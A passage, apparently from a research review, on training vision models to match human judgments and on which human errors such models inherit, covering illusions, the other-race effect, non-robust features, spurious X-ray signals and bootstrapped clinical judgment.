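|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in simple scenes, average error (lower is better) | CLIP | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| Finding the same garment in a shop's photos, first result correct | CLIP | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Outlining objects in ADE20k scenes, overlap with the correct outline | DINO | 0.342 | 0.391 |
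| Outlining objects in Pascal VOC photos, overlap with the correct outline | DINOv2 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Estimating depth in SUN-RGBD scenes, error (lower is better) | DINO | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| Estimating depth in NYUv2 scenes, error (lower is better) | DINOv2 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Counting improved in 35 of 36 comparisons, and garment search improved for all six models. Results were more mixed for segmentation (outlining objects), which improved in 16 of 20 comparisons, and for depth estimation, which improved in 27 of 36. The changes in depth estimation were often tiny. All four losses in segmentation were for DINOv2 on data sets included in its original training, so the new training may have weakened what it had learned from those images.

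Models mostly got worse at classifying natural photographs, and their results on specialized pictures such as medical images were mixed. Sundaram and colleagues suggest this depends on what people were comparing. Training on the NIGHTS choices makes a model more sensitive to number, pose and layout, which helps it count objects or find a particular jacket. But birds of different species can be almost the same in all three, and a model that has learned to treat them as similar will be worse at telling them apart.

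To test whether the kind of judgment mattered, the researchers repeated the training with equal amounts of other data. The THINGS choices made counting and garment search worse, and judgments about small distortions such as blur had little effect. AligNet's human data also came from THINGS, so the same judgments can help with some tasks and harm others. The training method matters too, since AligNet's included steps to protect the model's existing fine distinctions. With the NIGHTS choices, garment search improved quickly at first. It declined after about 1,000 training steps but stayed better than in the original model.

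A follow-up, *Beginning With You* (Hu, Wang and Zhao, 2025), suggests that the loss in classification isn't inevitable. It used the NIGHTS choices at the start of training instead of the end. The part of a CLIP model that processes pictures went through the human choices 32 times before ordinary training on millions of pictures. The finished model did better across 29 tests of classification without labeled examples. Perhaps the early human data gives the model a useful starting point, and the later training restores the distinctions that the human choices ignore.

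### The image regions that people click

The methods so far do not constrain which parts of a picture the model uses. Fel and colleagues developed a training method, the neural harmonizer, to address this. Its human data comes from an online game, ClickMe, in which a player reveals parts of a picture to a neural network that has to recognize the object. Averaging the players' clicks gives the human maps that Fel and colleagues had compared with the networks' own. The game produced these maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

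Before comparing a human map with the model's, the harmonizer puts the two on the same scale and sets everything below each map's average to zero. It then adds up the differences between them at several levels of blur, so that the model doesn't have to match every click exactly. The full loss is

λ₁ × (difference between the maps) + (classification error) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights).

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. A vision transformer's match with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the match between groups of people, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. Two older networks also improved on both measures, while a fourth, EfficientNetB0, matched the human maps much better but gained hardly any accuracy. The harmonized transformer was also closer to people in how quickly it recognized animals as more of a picture became visible, without being trained for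 this.

The accuracy gains probably come from discouraging shortcuts. A classifier can learn to recognize a fish from the hands of the angler holding it, and people don't click on the hands. But the same loss penalizes a model for using any region that people ignore, even if it contains useful evidence. Radiologists looking for lung nodules, for example, would click inside the lungs. Training a model to match their clicks would discourage it from using a breast mass outside the chest wall, even if its original training had taught it to use that region. The click maps also record what people think matters, which may differ from what their visual systems use.

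### Strong models that are unlike people

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, use information theory to explain why, if human-like representations help, some models with very different ones also perform well. In their example, Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. Both know *n* other objects, and Bob has to work out where the new one belongs among them. Alice helps by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the truck?" Each answer is one bit of information. But Bob has his own representations, and each of Alice's answers has probability ε of being false in them.

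This is equivalent to sending bits over a noisy line that flips each one with probability ε. The useful information per answer is

*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

and Bob needs a number of answers proportional to *d* log(*n*) / *C*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in which the objects vary. If he and Alice always agree, *C* is 1. If they disagree 10% of the time, *C* is 0.53, and he needs almost twice as many answers. At 50% *C* is zero, so no number of answers will help. At 90%, however, *C* is back to 0.53, because Bob can reverse everything Alice tells him. Learning from a few examples should therefore be easiest for models that agree with people very often or very rarely, which gives a U-shaped curve.

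Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. The models had to learn the categories of another photograph collection from 1 to 80 examples per category. Models that matched people very closely or very poorly did better than those in the middle. When the models had one example per category, distance from the middle explained about 20% of the variation in performance. The pattern also appeared in their accuracy on unusual pictures.

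| Match with people's similarity judgments | Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest models | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Five models closest to the average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Five lowest models | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

These groups are small, and the models in them differ in other ways besides how well they match people. When the researchers accounted for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between distance from the middle and accuracy on unusual pictures were only between 0.11 and 0.24. Certain training methods, such as learning from a larger model's outputs, also seemed to improve both the match with people and few-example learning, so the match may not be the cause of the better learning.

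The test doesn't quite fit the theory either. In the theory, the worst point is 50% agreement with people, the rate that random answers would give, and the models on the left side of the U agree less often than that. The test instead measured distance from the average of the 491 models. A model can be far below this average and still agree with people more than half the time. Its good performance would then need a different explanation, such as useful features that people don't rely on.

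The result suggests that a human-like representation is often sufficient for learning from a few examples but not necessary. Models called BEiT, for example, matched people very poorly and still learned well. Making such a model slightly more human-like might move it toward the middle of the curve, where models learned less well, and so hurt its learning. This remains a prediction, because the study compared different models and did not vary how human-like any single model was. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also expect human representations to help little in fields such as protein folding, where a model should follow the physics instead.

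The argument also takes Alice's answers as the target. If she has put the new object in the wrong place, and Bob represents things exactly as she does, he will learn that wrong place from the fewest possible answers.

### Whether the resemblance carries over

A model that has learned to match people on one task may not match them on another. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments. In the first, 91 people learned which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each of 120 pictured gifts, under a hidden rule based on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the picture was. In the second, 82 people chose between pairs of pictures to earn points under a similar rule. The researchers gave simple learning programs the representations of 86 models and tested how well they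 predicted people's choices, including the wrong ones.

They included three sets of human-aligned models: harmonized models, DreamSim models and models adjusted with gLocal, a forerunner of AligNet. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) explains that gLocal transforms a model's representations to fit people's odd-one-out choices while preserving which pictures are close neighbors. None of the three methods consistently improved the predictions over the same models without alignment, and DreamSim made them worse. The null result is fairly strong for gLocal, because the hidden rules came from the THINGS data on which its developers had trained it. On average, though, the harmonized and gLocal models learned the tasks more accurately.

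Models that matched the ClickMe maps more closely tended to predict human learning worse (a correlation of −0.48), while models that matched the odd-one-out choices more closely tended to predict it better (0.54). A model can apparently use the regions people click on and still group objects quite differently from people.

Even for a single task, it is hard to tell which model is most like people. Researchers often fit a linear transformation to each model before comparing it with human choices, as AligNet does with its teacher. For a representation of 768 numbers, the transformation has about 590,000 adjustable weights, which may be enough to make very different models look alike. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with data whose source they knew. They fitted 20 models to 4.5 million THINGS choices and used one of them to generate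 artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show. They then refitted all 20 models, including the one that had generated the data, from their original representations and tested how well each predicted these choices.

The model that generated the data should have won every time. With millions of artificial choices, it won less than 80% of the time, where chance was 5%, and more data did not solve the problem. The mistakes were systematic, with some models winning too often on data that others had generated. Avitan and Golan trace this mainly to the transformation, which changes how the representations are arranged, and to the number of dimensions that the transformed representations effectively use.

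AligNet's main results don't depend on picking the right model in this sense. Its student models matched people better on new judgments and did better on practical tasks. But a model's win in a comparison after flexible fitting is weak evidence that people see the world as it does, or that it will share their mistakes elsewhere.

### Which tasks gain, and what nobody has tested

The practical gains depend mostly on what people were judging. Judgments about broad categories help a model classify new pictures from one example and cope with unfamiliar subgroups. Judgments about number and layout help with counting and search, but they can blur the fine distinctions needed for classification. AligNet is also limited because it uses one fixed similarity for each pair of pictures, while people's judgments of similarity depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*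 (2026) addresses this problem.

None of these experiments tested whether the models had inherited human errors. Muttenthaler and colleagues raise the possibility, writing that "human judgment is full of flaws, intrinsic contradictions and discrepancies". They leave the problem of learning from people without copying their imperfections to future work. Sundaram and colleagues also warn that people's visual preferences may contain social biases.

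The benchmarks would also tend to miss such errors. Most of them ask a model to name everyday objects, which people do well, and ImageNet-A consists of pictures that people recognize better than models do. A model that becomes more human-like should score higher on a test like that, even if it gets worse at pictures that fool people.

Counting and depth would be better tests for human errors, because a computer-generated scene has a known number of objects and a sensor can measure distance. Sundaram and colleagues found that the average counting error fell, but they did not check whether the remaining errors were in the same direction as people's. A direct test would compare one model's answers before and after alignment on scenes where most people misjudge the number or the distance. If alignment moved the answers away from the correct value and toward the human one, the model would have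 learned the human error as well as the skill.

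## Errors that people and models share, and signals that people cannot see

A model can share an error with people without having learned it from them. Some human errors come from a way of judging that works better on average than the alternatives. Training a model for accuracy can lead it to judge the same way and make the same errors.

### Why a good observer has illusions

Faint stripes seem to move more slowly than bold stripes moving at the same speed, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. A thin rhombus moving horizontally seems to move diagonally when it is faint, but not when its contrast is high.

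Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explained these and several other illusions with two assumptions: the eye's measurements are noisy, and slow motion is more common than fast motion. An ideal observer would combine the two using Bayes' rule:

*P*(*v* | picture) ∝ *P*(picture | *v*) × *P*(*v*)

The prior, *P*(*v*), is the probability of each velocity *v* before the observer looks. The likelihood, *P*(picture | *v*), measures how well a velocity explains what the observer saw. A faint picture fits many velocities almost equally well, so the prior has more influence on the result.

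For stripes that move in one direction, and leaving out the random error in any single measurement, the best guess is

*v*\* = *v* × *S* / (*S* + σ²/σₚ²).

Here *v* is the true speed, *S* is the sum of the squared brightness changes across the picture, σ is the amount of noise, and σₚ is how widely the observer expects speeds to vary. Suppose σ²/σₚ² is 1 and *S* is 9 for bold stripes. The observer then guesses 90% of the true speed. Cutting the contrast to a third divides *S* by nine, and the guess falls to 50%.

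The Bayesian observer underestimates the speed of fast objects but makes smaller errors overall. Suppose the measurements have an error variance of *s*² and true speeds vary around zero with a variance of *p*². An observer who reports each measurement unchanged has an average squared error of *s*². The Bayesian observer's is *s*²*p*² / (*s*² + *p*²), which is always smaller, and half as large when the two variances are equal. Everyone with similar eyes and expectations will underestimate fast speeds in the same way, so this is a shared error.

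The rhombus illusion has the same explanation. A straight edge only reveals motion at right angles to itself, because sliding it along its own length changes nothing in the picture. The sides of a thin rhombus are almost parallel, so they provide little evidence about motion along their length, and the prior favors the slowest motion that fits, which is diagonal. The corners reveal the true direction, but they have too little influence when they are faint.

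Weiss and colleagues compared the model with earlier experiments and with three people who judged the motion of rhombuses of different widths. They set its one free parameter, σ/σₚ, by hand for each experiment. This choice did not create the illusion, because no setting could make the model judge thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones. They had no direct evidence for the slow-motion prior, and the simple model didn't match exactly how perceived speed depends on contrast. Their account therefore shows that good inference would produce these illusions under reasonable assumptions, but doesn't prove that human vision is optimal.

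Some human errors, such as some illusions about speed, probably result from sound inference from poor evidence. A model with the same evidence could avoid such an illusion only by making larger errors elsewhere. A model with a better camera could avoid it without those larger errors, unless its developers trained it to match people's judgments of speed.

### Illusions in image networks

Networks that learn from pictures reproduce several human illusions. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists brightness illusions in filters adapted to natural images, and illusory surfaces in networks that reconstruct a picture from its edges. *The Art of Deception* (2024) reports human-like shifts in brightness and color inside diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The researchers used these models to create new illusions in realistic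 images, and these fooled people too.

In *Seeing what is not there*, Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2026) studied illusory contours. In a Kanizsa figure, shapes with pieces cut out make people see the edges of another shape that isn't there. The researchers trained networks to outline simple geometric shapes, then tested them on Kanizsa figures. A network that had learned to outline only the visible parts of objects found 16% of the illusory shapes. One that had also learned to work out the hidden parts found 28%. Neither detected an extra shape in any of 123 control figures, where people generally don't see one either.

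The networks' early training on natural photographs also seems to matter. When the researchers kept the layers from that training fixed, the networks found 62% of illusory shapes, up from 28%, but did somewhat worse on real shapes. This exploratory result suggests that the networks learned to complete edges from photographs, where edges that line up often belong to the same object and completing them is usually right. The networks had no descriptions of illusions to learn from.

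### Models that recognize famous illusions

Models that take both pictures and text can also learn about illusions from the many texts that explain them. An early study, *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), found that larger models gave more human-like answers. But it tested at most four sizes of any model, and many answers were unusable because the models called identical objects different even without an illusion.

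Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, found that models also make the opposite error, reporting an illusion where there is none. Ullman altered ten famous illusions so that they were no longer deceptive. In the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them seem to differ in length, but in Ullman's version the lines really did differ. The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question included the phrase "In the following visual illusion".

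Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, measured the same problem in 15 models from 2025 or earlier. They took classic illusions, in which two things look different but are the same, and changed the pictures to reverse the correct answer. They did this with and without the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite.

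| Model | Classic illusion | Changed illusion | Original control | Changed control | Illusion multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.2% | 9.0% | 93.5% | 30.4% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 46.2% | 47.4% | 55.9% | 66.1% | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
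| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7% | 23.1% | 89.0% | 30.3% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 89.3% | 24.2% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.5% | 32.7% | 93.8% | 28.8% | 0.47 |

The illusion multiplier is the change in accuracy on the illusions divided by the change on the controls. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 points on the illusions and 44 on the controls, so part of its failure came from differences that were hard to see. The rest probably came from recognizing the figure and giving the well-known answer that the two things are equal. The multiplier rose with model size in the GPT-5 family, but among the Qwen3 models it was highest for the middle-sized one.

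A prompt telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on altered versions of size illusions by 64 points but lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84 points. The model apparently switched from nearly always answering "the same" to usually answering "different".

Newer models distinguish fact from appearance well. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked which line is actually longer, or a similar question, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. When asked which line looks longer, it gave the illusion answer nearly 90% of the time even when the prompt stated that the lines were equal.

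These answers depended partly on the picture. Watanabe reversed the elements that cause each illusion, which should make the other line look longer. With reasoning turned on, Sonnet picked the side that people would pick in 85% of the answers that named a side, and 16 of the 25 illusions had an effect that depended on the picture. For Haiku without reasoning, only 6 did. But both models also reported a triangle in at least 90% of answers about a Kanizsa figure whose cut-outs faced outward, where people see none. They also gave the usual answer to versions of several other figures that cause no illusion.

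Sonnet's correct answers about physical facts suggest that these illusions don't prevent it from detecting what is physically there. It also nearly always noticed a real 10% difference in pictures without the elements that cause the illusion, but Watanabe didn't test pictures that had both. A model could therefore pass by recognizing famous figures and answering "the same", and GPT-5 seems to have failed by doing this. Watanabe also notes that the data can't show whether a model sees the illusion or has learned how people describe it.

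### The other-race effect

The clearest evidence that pictures alone can produce a human-like error comes from face recognition. People recognize faces of their own race more accurately than other faces, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) looked for this effect in software from a 2006 competition, using the task of deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. They combined the scores of eight algorithms from Western countries and, separately, those of five from East Asia.

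At the strict settings that security systems use, where false matches must be rare, the Western combination did better on Caucasian faces and the East Asian combination did better on East Asian faces. In a second test, with 80 pairs of faces and across all settings, both combinations did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western one. Phillips and colleagues also tested 26 students on these pairs and found that the race of the faces affected the students' accuracy less than the algorithms'.

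The researchers had no access to the training pictures, so they could only suggest that each group of developers had used more local faces. Later experiments controlled the training pictures. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks only on White adults and tested them on White and Asian faces. They measured AUC, the chance that a network rates a random pair of photos of one person as more similar than a random pair of photos of different people (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUC was 0.016 higher for White faces than for Asian faces in networks trained on fewer than 10 pictures, and 0.175 higher in networks trained on tens of thousands, mainly because these had improved so much on White faces.

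Retraining a face network on a collection of pictures with more Asian faces can also reverse the effect, as Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) showed in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*.

The labels in these experiments were people's identities, not opinions about how similar two faces looked. A developer could check every label, find no mistakes, and still end up with a model that makes the error, because the error comes from which faces are in the collection. Only people with similar experience share the error, so a reviewer who grew up among other faces may catch it.

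### Training on the error itself

Developers can also build a human error into a model deliberately. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) asked 78 people which of two edited faces looked more like the original. Participants were more sensitive to proportions such as forehead height in faces from their own group, and to skin color and cheek shape in faces from other groups. The researchers built this difference into their model to predict whether people would notice an edit, but it would be a defect in software that checks passports.

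*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from 2021. Kubota and colleagues trained networks on people's judgments of illusions, and the networks matched those judgments closely and sometimes exaggerated the illusion.

A shared error can therefore come from the pictures, from people's descriptions, or from human judgments used as targets. If the pictures are responsible, training on different pictures should change the error, as it did for Tian and colleagues. If a model is repeating descriptions, it will still tend to give the same answer even after someone removes whatever causes the illusion. Developers can check whether human judgments are responsible by comparing the same model before and after training on them.

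### Useful features that people do not see

Models can also use information that people miss. In the blur experiment, removing fine detail made a model's errors more human-like but also reduced the number of correct answers. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied this kind of information in their 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is a picture with a tiny change, usually too small for people to notice, that makes a model give the wrong answer.

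They define a feature *f*(*x*) as a number calculated from a picture *x*, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes, let the label *y* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if the average of

min over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)

is also above zero, where δ is any change within a small limit. In other words, the feature still helps after an opponent has made the worst allowed change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but fails this test.

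To show that such features contain real information, the researchers slightly altered small photographs from CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network put each one in another, randomly chosen class. They labeled each photograph with its new class, so a picture that people would still see as a dog might be labeled "cat", and trained a new network only on these pictures. The new network correctly classified 63% of normal, correctly labeled photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The tiny changes must have included patterns that real cats also have.

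In a harder version, the researchers always moved each class to the next one on the list, so the visible object consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network was still right 44% of the time. Not every adversarial example contains useful information, however. In a published response, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the real classes.

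Adversarial training makes a network rely on robust features by training it on pictures altered, within set limits, to mislead it as much as possible. Suppose an animal's outline identifies it 90% of the time and small changes can't affect the outline. A faint texture identifies it 97% of the time, but an attacker can always reverse the texture. Ordinary training favors the texture, so the network gets 97% of unaltered pictures right. Adversarial training favors the outline, because the texture would always mislead the network under attack, so the network gets 90% of unaltered pictures right. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved a similar tradeoff for a simple kind of data, where accuracy under attack must approach zero as ordinary accuracy approaches 100%.

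Adversarial training now reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures less than it used to. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 87%, and the network classified only about 46% of attacked pictures correctly. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached almost 94% on unaltered pictures and 74% on attacked ones, using a larger network and many generated training pictures. The best ordinary networks were then close to 100%, so the robust network still made several more errors per hundred unaltered pictures.

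Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%, both for networks and for people. Some attacks change a tiny picture so much that its original label no longer fits, so part of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy comes from a flaw in the test. On unaltered pictures, though, ignoring non-robust features can still lower accuracy.

### Race in X-rays

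Medical images contain a signal of patients' race that experts can't see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' recorded (mostly self-reported) race from these images. Radiologists don't know how to do this, but on X-rays the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals that had supplied no training images.

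Neither body mass index nor the diseases on record accounted for the result. They predicted race with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61, respectively. The networks could predict race from images of different parts of the body, and even from images filtered so heavily that experts could no longer tell they were X-rays. This makes the signal hard to remove by cropping or blurring the images.

Some of the signal may come from outside patients' bodies. In 2024, William Lotter found that the way technicians take and process chest X-rays also affects networks' predictions of race. Recorded race is a social category, and it can be related to which hospital a patient visits and what equipment the staff use.

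Being able to predict race also doesn't make race useful for diagnosis. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, a model trained on their reports could use this signal to repeat the pattern. A radiologist looking at the same image couldn't see that the model was using it.

### Marks that identify a hospital

Other invisible signals are accidents of how people collected the data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues studied models that detect pneumonia. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health did. A network could tell with more than 99.9% accuracy which of the two had supplied an X-ray. Some of the clues were in the corners, where technicians had placed metal markers.

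Knowing only which collection an X-ray came from was enough to score well on diagnosis. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have the disease than every patient from the other collection gave an AUC of 0.86. The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same sources but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

To check the cause, Zech and colleagues changed how common pneumonia was in each collection. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the original collections. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one collection, the network's score on the original collections rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

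### Telling a useful signal from a spurious one

A radiologist can't settle the question by looking at the image, because both kinds of signal may be invisible. Testing at a new hospital would expose a model that relies on one hospital's metal markers. But a signal that works at every hospital may still be evidence of something other than the disease. The race signal held up at new hospitals, and it could still lead to worse care if doctors at many hospitals make the same mistakes.

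Developers can compare patients from the same hospital whose X-rays came from the same type of machine. If the model still identifies who is ill, the hospital's identity can't be the explanation. Developers can also cover the corners of the image, or equalize the rate of disease across hospitals as Zech and colleagues did, and see whether the model's advantage disappears.

The target also has to be something other than a doctor's reading of the same image. For instance, a model trained on patients' reports of pain found evidence in knee X-rays that the standard grading system misses. A biopsy result or a later diagnosis can also serve as the target. A signal that predicts such results among comparable patients, and at new hospitals, is probably useful even if no expert can see it in the image.

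## Why a copy of human judgment loses random error and keeps shared error

A model trained only on human judgments can be more accurate than the people who made them. Psychologists showed this decades ago with models so simple that we can calculate which errors disappear in the copy and which remain.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on a scale from least to most psychotic, knowing that the alternative diagnosis was neurosis. In an early example of imitation, Goldberg then fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings. The formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, using the weights that best reproduce that psychologist's ratings. The fitting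 did not use the patients' diagnoses, so each formula was a copy of one psychologist's judgment.

Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation with the diagnosis on record, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Copy of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Copy of the average of all 29 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
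| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate of the 29 copies | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

For 86% of the psychologists, the copy was more accurate than they were. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the copies were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. But the typical gain was small, and the copy was still much less accurate than the formula fitted to the diagnoses.

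### The lens model equation

The lens model treats a judge as someone who sees the outcome only through a set of cues, such as the 11 scores. It splits the judge's accuracy, *r*ₐ, into parts:

*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

| Term | What it measures | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*ₑ | How well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.46 |
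| *R*ₛ | How well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| *G* | Correlation between the predictions of these two formulas | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| *C* | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.13 |

*R*ₛ falls below 1 when a judge is inconsistent, for instance because they are tired or distracted. It also falls when the judge combines the scores in ways that a weighted sum can't express. If those ways are useful, *C* is above zero.

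To find the accuracy of the copy, put the copy into the equation as if it were the judge. A linear formula predicts the copy's ratings perfectly, so *R*ₛ is 1. This makes √(1 − *R*ₛ²) zero, and the whole second term disappears. *R*ₑ and *G* stay the same, because the patients and the weights are the same. The accuracy of the copy is therefore

*r*ₘ = *G* *R*ₑ,

which is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the typical psychologist, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second adds about 0.05. Copying raised the first term from 0.24 to 0.31 by removing inconsistency, but it lost the 0.05 that came from useful nonlinear judgment.

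The equation also explains why a copy of the 29 psychologists' average judgment was slightly less accurate than the average itself (0.33 compared with 0.35). Averaging had already removed much of the random error, so copying had less left to remove, and it lost more of the nonlinear knowledge.

### Why copying cannot repair the weights

*G* measures how well the judge's weighting of the cues matches their real value. Suppose two unrelated scores are equally useful for predicting a diagnosis, but a psychologist uses only one of them. *G* is then the correlation between the psychologist's formula and the best one, which is 1/√2, or about 0.71. More ratings from the same psychologist would not raise *G*, because the psychologist would ignore the same score every time.

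Asking more psychologists would help if they weighted the scores wrongly in different ways. Suppose each of the 29 had a *G* of 0.68, and their departures from the best formula were unrelated. The *G* of their average would then be

0.68 / √(0.68² + (1 − 0.68²) / 29),

or about 0.98. In Goldberg's data it was only 0.72, so most of the misweighting must have been a shared error. Goldberg quotes a warning about this from 1965, in which Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser pointed out that if judges have common misconceptions about some of the information, a simulation of the judges will weight it wrongly too.

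The study can't detect errors that the psychologists shared with the clinicians who made the recorded diagnoses, although those clinicians had more information than the 11 scores.

A judge's own weights may contribute little to the copy's success. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared copies of judges with two other kinds of formula: one whose weights were random in size but correct in sign, and one that weighted every cue equally.

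| Task | Judge | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
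| Value of ellipses under a hidden rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In all five studies, the copy did better than the judge, and equal weights did better than the copy. Random weights also did better than the copy in three of the studies. Most of the copy's advantage over the judge therefore came from applying a reasonable formula consistently, and many other formulas would have worked just as well.

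People still had to choose the cues and work out whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, which the formulas couldn't do. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. The doctors had seen the relevant signs but combined them badly. A formula trained to copy their ratings would have repeated that mistake, while training on survival times made use of what they had seen.

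### When the copy does worse

Researchers call this kind of copying bootstrapping. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, including medical diagnosis, stock prices and weather. On average, the copy's correlation with the correct answer was 0.07 higher than the judge's (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13).

The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. The difference between the two groups may not be real. In a second analysis, which corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error, the average gain was 0.23 and experts gained slightly more than novices.

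Copies did not always do better than the people they copied. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 10 tasks in which the copies were not superior, but the values they list for each task show 11 in which the copy did worse and 6 in which it tied. Copies did worst, by 0.14 to 0.19, in a study where people estimated patients' IQ from their answers to an inkblot test. They also did worse by 0.08 when managers predicted the success of life insurance salesmen and by 0.06 when polygraph interpreters judged whether someone was lying.

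According to the lens model equation, a copy does worse when

*C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²) > *G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ),

which means that the judge's nonlinear knowledge is worth more than the consistency the copy adds. This could explain the inkblot result, but the study had only 30 profiles with ten cues each, so the fitted weights may also have been poor.

A badly designed formula can also make a judge look hard to copy. Dawes reports a study by Robert Libby in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers judged about 74% of the firms correctly and their copies about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own copy. Goldberg noticed that several of the financial ratios were very unevenly distributed, rescaled them, and fitted the formulas again. This time 72% of the copies beat their officers.

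### Models that reproduce a range of answers

A linear formula gives one rating per patient, so random error drops out during fitting. A flexible network trained to predict a number behaves similarly but can also learn nonlinear patterns that the formula misses. The four radiologists who measured a 10 mm nodule at 7, 8, 8 and 9 mm had an average squared error of 4.5. A model that learned to answer 8 mm would have a squared error of 4, because it would lose the 0.5 that came from random differences but keep the radiologists' average underestimate of 2 mm.

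Language models instead learn a probability for every possible continuation of a text and then draw one at random, so a model that imitates people perfectly will make their random errors as often as they do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when such a model can still do better than everyone who produced its training data.

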